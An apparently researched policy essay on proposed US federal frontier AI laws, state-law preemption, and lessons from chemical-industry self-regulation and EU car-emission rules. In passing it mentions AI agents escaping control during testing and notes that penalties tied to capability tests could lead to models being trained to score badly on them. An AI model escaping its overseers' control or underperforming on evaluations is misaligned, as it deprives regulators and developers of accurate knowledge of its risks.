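In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would impose federal duties on AI developers and override state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and hire government-licensed outside auditors, called independent verification organisations. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section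 Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

Trahan's office wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and "preempt" others. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself doesn't make this distinction. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal version of the frontier laws, but state legislatures couldn't strengthen it.

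The office compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act and to the federal law on children's online privacy. The privacy law is a fair comparison because it lets state attorneys general enforce federal rules and overrides inconsistent state rules. But the Clean Air Act is a poor comparison because it generally lets states set stricter limits for factories and power plants, and California can get permission to set stricter limits for cars.

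One part of the draft would have made a legal duty voluntary again. In 2023 companies promised the White House to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio. California later made marking compulsory for AI companies with more than a million monthly users. The draft would have overridden part of that law and asked NIST, the federal standards agency, to write voluntary standards instead.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state laws so broadly. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), noted that the framework and audit duties would also expire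 after three years. States would regain their powers just as the federal duties ended, which might have pushed Congress to act again or left a gap while state legislatures caught up.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It narrows the override to three subjects but removes the three-year limit.

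The text in the U.S. House of Representatives is stronger than S.B. 53 in several ways. A new Under Secretary of Commerce must set minimum requirements for company frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, while S.B. 53 sets no such minimum. The fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that keeps a model on sale for ninety days in breach of a framework could be fined $90 million. Developers must report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt, which would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face.

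The bill also covers some companies that S.B. 53 does not require to publish a framework. A frontier developer counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. A new laboratory with a lot of investor money but few customers would therefore have to publish a framework.

The federal bill is weaker than S.B. 53 on false statements. S.B. 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The federal bill penalises developers for false statements in only three documents: the report accompanying a new model, the registration filed by large developers, and the report that the largest developers send the government after an outside assessment. In the report on a new model, it bans only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. A chief executive who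 exaggerated a model's safeguards in an interview could violate S.B. 53 but none of these federal rules, although general consumer-protection law might still apply.

The bill has no whistleblower protections, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, although the June draft had a whole section on them. An employee could report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary and still be fired for it. California's ban on retaliation would arguably survive, because whistleblowing isn't one of the three subjects on which the bill overrides state law.

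### How far the FRONTIER Act's override reaches

The three subjects are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws on these subjects that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The state's testing requirement in the earlier example would be void because the bill explicitly covers outside evaluation as a condition of release.

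The word "new" is ambiguous. It might mean obligations that a state adds after the federal law passes, in which case California could keep enforcing S.B. 53. It might also mean any obligation that isn't in the federal law. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, so the sponsors intend something closer to the second reading. But courts start from the words of a statute, and Congress could settle the matter by deleting "new".

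The clause may block mild state laws while leaving strict ones in force. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban isn't a rule about transparency, auditing or incident reporting, so the clause doesn't clearly cover it. A state might therefore be able to ban a model's release even if it couldn't require the developer to disclose how it tests the model. The developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with a federal scheme that leaves the first decision to developers, and *Geier* gives that argument some support.

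The same problem arises with the bill that California's Attorney General and Senator Josh Becker announced in December. The FRONTIER Act might leave in place the bill's limit on computing power for self-improving AI, but it would almost certainly override the provision for independently verified safety reports.

The override also covers more companies than the federal duties do. The duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but states would lose power over anyone who builds an AI model. Suppose a better training method lets a company use half that much computing to build a model as dangerous as today's largest. The company would have no duties under the act, and no state could require it to disclose the danger. Only Congress could change that, because the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

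The bill would also leave a gap at the start. It sets no later date for the override, so state laws would be overridden as soon as it took effect, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework duty that day, and the federal duty might not begin until 1 March 2028. The duty to hire licensed verifiers could come even later. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the same complaint about verification in the group's statement on the bill, and added that the override would permanently constrain states (ARI).

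The sponsors responded to some of the criticism of their June draft. In comments collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower override. The exact wording of the override will matter most in the updated version, which Trahan summarised on 19 November, because much already depends on the word "new".

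### Powers that no company volunteered

Much of the FRONTIER Act comes from company practice. Companies chose danger thresholds, described how they protected model weights and published reports with new models before any law required them to. The act's annual audit and 72-hour deadline come from state laws instead.

No voluntary commitment gave the government the power to stop a model. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds, but each company decided for itself when it had reached that point. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company if the Secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could also describe what the developer must fix.

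A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for ten years. A company can't challenge an order in court until it is final, except on constitutional grounds.

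The trigger may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm needn't be close. That would let the government act before a disaster, which is the purpose of the power, but it would also give a Secretary who disliked a particular company considerable discretion to act against it.

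The bill limits federal power too. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the administration used an export-control order to make Anthropic withdraw two models. To do that again because of such a risk, officials would need written findings and would eventually have to go before a judge.

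Other members of Congress have proposed similar or stronger powers:

- Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would keep an advanced system off the market until it met federal safety criteria. The Department of Energy would run the tests (Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025)).
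- The Senate draft of September would have given developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Stan reported that companies could have challenged a decision in federal court, and that the negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were still divided over who should run the safety tests. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

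The Senate draft shows that a federal law can bar states from setting stricter rules and still be strict itself. A law that let the government block unsafe models would require far more than any current state law, but how much protection it gave would depend on whether the government used that power.

### A federal floor

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, backed by civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said it leaves room for her state and others to set their own safeguards, so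 support for keeping state powers isn't limited to Democrats. The sponsors are still writing the bill.

The table compares the main proposals. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Framework duty | Enforcement | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Lawsuits against states; limits on some broadband money | None by itself; asks Congress for an override | In effect |
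| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Publish and follow a framework | Up to $1 million a day; court orders | Overrides laws on developing models, for three years | Discussion draft; the frontier part became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimums | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders | Overrides laws on transparency, auditing and incident reports, with no time limit | In House committees; updated text to follow |
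| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unpublished; includes a duty of care | Power to block a release | Overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled; no public text |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Safety frameworks | Civil penalties; emergency power | States may require more | Outline only |

In June the House science committee advanced a separate, more modest Obernolte bill that would establish CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models, in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A permanent office would be useful whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules, because someone has to write the minimum requirements in either case.

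### What the developers have asked for

The largest developers have wanted a national standard since at least early 2025, but they have changed their minds about what it should require.

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government be exempt from state AI laws. Google also asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In August OpenAI made a narrower version of its request in a letter to California Governor Newsom.

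By June 2026, the proposed federal requirements were stricter. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for a federal framework, apparently OpenAI's, that would make every developer submit its models to CAISI before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. That capacity is small, since CAISI's yearly budget was $15 million when the June draft proposed $100 million. Developers would also remain liable for severe harms, with no general exemption for passing the evaluation.

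Anthropic opposed overriding state AI laws without federal rules to replace them. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The company endorsed S.B. 53 that September but said it would prefer a federal law. By November 2026 Amodei was asking for a much stricter law, with compulsory audits and limits on self-improving AI.

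Meta put more of its effort into elections. In 2025 it set up political committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

These positions changed as the alternatives did. In early 2025 a company could hope for no binding law, so it could seriously offer voluntary cooperation instead. Once three states had laws and the summer's security incidents had frightened Congress, a federal statute resembling the state laws would add little to what the companies already had to do and could protect them from stricter laws. The same incidents may also have changed some executives' views about the danger.

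### The case for one rule and the case for many

Supporters of an override say that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors rely heavily on this argument in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The argument is weaker than it sounds for frontier safety, because only three states have such laws and New York copied most of California's. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline. The extra cost is mostly paperwork, and it falls on some of the world's richest companies.

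A better argument is that the risk is national. A company generally releases the same model everywhere, so one large state's ban could keep it from people who have no vote there. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign attackers that a state regulator would lack. If two states gave opposite instructions about the same dangerous model, somebody would have to settle the dispute quickly.

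An override may also be needed to get enough votes for any federal duties. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the FRONTIER Act, called it imperfect but wanted a bill that could pass this Congress. The SAFE AI Act will be a test of whether an override is necessary, since it already has a Republican sponsor without one.

Opponents worry that states will give up working protections in exchange for promises of federal ones. In September, ARI and other groups asked the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker national standards, and to let the government, not the companies, set binding rules. Their concern became more pressing on 18 November, when California published recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. If Congress first limits what states can require, parts of that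 plan may never take effect.

States can also correct their mistakes sooner than Congress can. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, while Congress can take years to amend a law that everyone agrees is out of date. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection with a yearly review of its minimum requirements, but the review can't change the act's scope.

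CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy". States can run only limited experiments on frontier AI, because the same few companies sell the same models in every state, so nobody can compare a state with safer models to one without. States can still find out whether a reporting deadline is practical or whether enough qualified auditors exist. Illinois's audits won't begin before January 2028, so a federal override next year would end that experiment before it produced results.

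Congress could get most of the benefits of a national rule with less risk by overriding each state duty only when an equivalent federal duty is in force. S.B. 53 already treats incident reports this way. Under this approach, S.B. 53's framework duty would last until the federal one could be enforced, and a state could keep an audit requirement until licensed verifiers were ready to do the work.

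## The argument for voluntary commitments first, premise by premise

A federal override could turn what companies already do into the most that states may require. People who want companies to go first usually hope for the opposite, that voluntary commitments will teach legislators how to write a stricter law later. Their argument has four premises:

1. Regulators do not yet know what to require.
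2. Company practice produces that knowledge.
3. The threat of a law keeps companies honest in the meantime.
4. The later law can require more than companies offered.

The argument depends on all four premises. If regulators already know enough, they have no reason to wait. If a later law can't go beyond what companies offered, the public will have waited for a law that only repeats the companies' own rules. California's working group on frontier models came close to making the whole argument, but it wanted the state to require disclosure from the start.

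### What regulators don't know

Rishi Sunak cited regulators' ignorance when he declined to rush into AI legislation in 2023, and the American Enterprise Institute has made a similar point about how fast the technology changes. The best theoretical support comes from Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which distinguishes three things a regulator can do. It can prescribe a technique, which works if companies are alike and the regulator knows which technique is effective. It can limit the harmful result, which works if somebody can measure that result. Or it can make each company study its own risks, write a plan and follow it, which works where companies differ and results are hard to measure. American seafood processors, for example, have to identify the points where their fish could become contaminated and monitor them.

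Frontier AI fits the description well, since developers work differently from one another and nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe. But Coglianese and Lazer were describing binding law, so their theory supports S.B. 53, which makes developers write plans and follow them, much better than the voluntary Seoul commitments.

There is also some evidence that compulsory planning works. *Are management-based regulations effective?* studied just over 31,000 American factories after 14 states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Factories under these laws cut toxic releases more than other factories did. A regulator who doesn't know the right safety limit can therefore still pass a useful law.

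Some rules also don't depend on knowing where the danger thresholds are. Legislators didn't need new science to require an internal auditor or a report when a model escapes from a test. Defenders of waiting can answer that even simple rules go wrong, as California's definition of a reportable incident did. But lack of knowledge wasn't the problem, since New York's legislature had already passed a broader definition and then gave it up.

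### Whether company practice teaches anyone else

The California Legislature and Anthropic have both treated company practice as a source for later laws. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is one way to check this idea, because researchers have studied it for more than twenty years.

The main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care in October 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed, partly because of the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets for cutting pollution and graded its own progress, much as AI developers set their own thresholds. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the program's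 first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

Such a programme could still work without penalties, because members met often, shared methods and could embarrass companies that lagged behind. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They collected reports of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its size in the same industry.

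Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that check has little statistical power because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence that Responsible Care did harm is therefore weak. There is better evidence that it failed to speed up its members' improvement, since none of the main estimates showed them improving faster. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in the same years, so a regulator who looked only at the total could easily have called the programme a success.

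Later studies estimated that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. Another method put the benefit at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so its size is very uncertain.

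One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. Companies may have learned a good deal from each other but applied only what was profitable. If so, AI developers should learn more from voluntary practice about protecting their valuable model weights than about when to withhold a profitable model.

Companies may also keep what they learn to themselves. Johnston, in a Harvard working paper, points out that if all companies have a reason to hide bad news and exaggerate good news, the market won't produce the information that outsiders need. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because federal law had made factories report their toxic releases since 1987. They doubted that a similar study would be possible in many other industries.

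AI companies have voluntarily published some bad news, including Anthropic's admission that its tests couldn't determine how dangerous its models were. But a regulator writing a containment rule would have wanted to know, long before there was a lawsuit, how often OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing.

The usual reply is that outside auditors can make private knowledge trustworthy. Andrew King endorses impartial checks in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, and adds that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox helped to improve Responsible Care. The programme made outside certification compulsory from 2005. The results were disappointing:

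- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants.
- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But the certifiers checked management systems, and a company can have an orderly system for reaching an easy target. Illinois's auditors will face the same problem.

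### Whether the threat of law keeps companies honest

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the classic case for this premise in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They recommend that a regulator begin with persuasion and move up to warnings, fines and loss of a licence if a company won't cooperate. Persuasion works because the company knows the regulator can escalate. The White House commitments included only the persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite also propose "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them or sends them back, and the state punishes violations. S.B. 53 has this structure, except that nobody has to approve the rules.

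American nuclear power is the most encouraging example. After the Three Mile Island accident, the operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. He also notes that regulation had weakened economic competition among the operators, which it has not done among frontier AI developers.

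European carmakers faced a vaguer threat. In 1998 their association promised to cut the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was about 25% below the 1995 average of 186 grams, according to the reference site DieselNet. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reported that the companies wanted to avoid EU legislation.

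The European carmakers missed the target. Their average for 2008 was 153.3 grams, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). They had promised to cut 46 grams from their 1995 average and cut about 33, a little over 70% of that.

Between 2000 and 2006, the European carmakers' average emissions fell by 1.6 grams a year. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a binding law, and over the next two years the average fell by about 3.75 grams a year. This fits the idea that companies respond to a threat once it becomes concrete, but other things changed too. T&E's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the new fuel-saving models of 2008 to the coming law, record oil prices and new car taxes, and the financial crisis may also have contributed to the faster fall.

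For almost nine years, the possibility of a law was not enough to keep carmakers on track to meet their commitments, even though the Commission published their results every year. AI developers have had at least as much reason to doubt that a law would follow, since S.B. 1047 was vetoed and the British bill never appeared.

A successful voluntary programme can also weaken the threat of regulation it depends on. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how much an accident at one chemical company hurt the others. The damage grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry began regulating itself. Since members' pollution didn't fall any faster, the programme seems to have done more for the industry's reputation than for the people living nearby, which is the danger in models of forestalling.

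A promise made under threat may even be less sincere. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised the environmental regulator that they would audit themselves. These facilities were more likely to follow through if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

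Toffel and Short (2011) later found a more hopeful result. Facilities that reported their own violations and committed to police themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. But all these facilities already had to obey the Clean Air Act, so their promises helped to enforce an existing law. Neither study shows what happens when companies make promises before there is a law to enforce, as AI developers did in 2023.

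Inspection seems to matter more than the threat of a future statute, so a legislature could keep companies more honest by giving inspectors access to their records now, before anyone knows what the final safety rules should be. That access would usually require either a law or the companies' consent, as the UK's AI Security Institute has found.

### Whether the later law can require more

Ziosi and colleagues defend S.B. 53 on the understanding that stronger rules can follow. The carmakers' pledge shows that this can happen. T&E writes that the pledge's failure inspired the binding targets the EU adopted in April 2009.

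The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and 95 grams from 2020. A manufacturer had to pay for each year it missed its own target. The EU had wanted 120 grams by 2012, but the legislators left the last 10 grams to other measures, such as biofuels. The 130-gram average required more than the carmakers' pledge of 140 grams, but less than the 120 grams their agreement had mentioned as a possible next step.

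It worked very well as measured by official emissions. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) reports that these fell by about 1% a year under the pledge and 3% a year afterwards, and that manufacturers reached the 130-gram target two years early.

On the road, cars improved much less. Tietge and colleagues compared official figures with the fuel about 1.3 million cars actually used. Real emissions were about 8% above the official figure in 2001 and 39% above it in 2017. Over that period, the official average fell 30%, from 170 to 119 grams. Adding the gap back gives a fall of only 10%, from roughly 184 grams to 165. The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) found that the real emissions of new cars didn't fall at all between 2009 and 2019, mainly because manufacturers concentrated on doing well in the laboratory.

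The drafters of the 2009 law explicitly followed the approach of the voluntary commitments, counting only the emissions measured in the official laboratory test. In this case the commitments did set the terms of the law. They weren't the only cause, because the EU already used the test to approve new cars and might have chosen it anyway.

The test also looked better in the voluntary years than it was. Manufacturers had less reason to exploit its loopholes when missing a target carried no penalty, and an earlier study by the same research organisation found that the gap widened faster after 2007. Regulators can therefore draw the wrong lesson about a measure from how it works under a voluntary commitment. AI developers now use tests of biological and cyber skills to decide on their own safeguards. If a law attached heavy penalties to the scores, a developer would have a reason to train its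 model to do badly on those tests, and years of honest voluntary use wouldn't show how easy that is.

Three US state laws already let each company choose its own thresholds, an idea taken from the Seoul commitments. Later texts can still be stricter, as the EU's code of practice is and the FRONTIER Act and California's December bills would be. But the California bills followed a summer of security incidents, which may have influenced legislators more than anything they learned from company frameworks.

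### How long the sequence takes

Even if all four premises hold, the sequence takes time. For car emissions, it took 22 years. Carmakers made their promise in 1998. By 2006 they were clearly going to miss the target. The law came in 2009, and its first targets applied from 2012. A better emissions test became compulsory for newly approved models in 2017, and emissions on the road began to fall significantly in 2020, largely because of electric cars.

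AI legislators have moved faster than car regulators did, but AI models also change faster than cars. At least four and a half years will pass between the White House commitments and Illinois's first compulsory outside audits. By then, the models those audits were meant for may be obsolete.

Defenders of going slowly can reply that if the technology changes that fast, a detailed rule from 2023 would also have been obsolete by 2026, and harder to correct than a company policy. This reply has force against technical limits, but much less against duties such as reporting incidents or letting inspectors in, which don't depend on how a particular generation of models works.

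### The case for binding minimum rules first

The alternative is to begin with a modest binding minimum and let companies do more voluntarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants such a minimum in federal law, and Dario Amodei now supports binding rules too. Their position also depends on premises that could be false.

The argument assumes that legislators can identify some practices that are clearly too weak, which is easier than identifying the best one. The SaferAI researchers' scores suggest that on most subjects a legislature could require more than the typical company promises without requiring anything that every company has refused.

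It also assumes that competition would gradually weaken voluntary restraint, as companies' revisions of their policies suggest. But a common minimum relieves that pressure only among companies the law covers, and a developer abroad could still undercut them.

Supporters also reject the idea that knowledge has to come from voluntary practice. Compulsory reporting of toxic releases began two years before Responsible Care, and the public learned more about the programme from those reports than from the members' own assessments. Massachusetts likewise passed its boiler law before the engineers finished their code. A reporting duty gives regulators information about companies that would never have volunteered, including the worst ones.

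Finally, supporters think a late rule is more dangerous than an imperfect one, because a legislature can amend a bad law but nobody can undo a catastrophe. This is persuasive if legislators do amend bad laws. The EU kept its flawed car test for eight years after making the targets binding, although researchers had documented the growing gap by 2012. During that time, the law rewarded engineering that saved drivers little fuel. A binding test score for AI could likewise draw a developer's best safety staff into working to pass the test.

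Binding rules can also favour large companies, which spread the cost of compliance over more sales. The EU had to write separate targets for small carmakers. A frontier AI law can exempt small developers too, but a small developer's model may be just as dangerous as a large one's, so the exemption reduces safety more than it does for cars.

The EU has since tried to limit the damage from a poor test. In 2022 it began collecting data from fuel meters in new cars to see how far laboratory results differ from real driving. The closest equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's test results with incidents and misuse after release, and to give a regulator the power to replace a test that stops predicting them. Measuring the gap doesn't close it, though, and Clean Energy Wire (2024) reported that the gap had grown again under the new car test, from 8% in 2018 to 14.1% in 2022.
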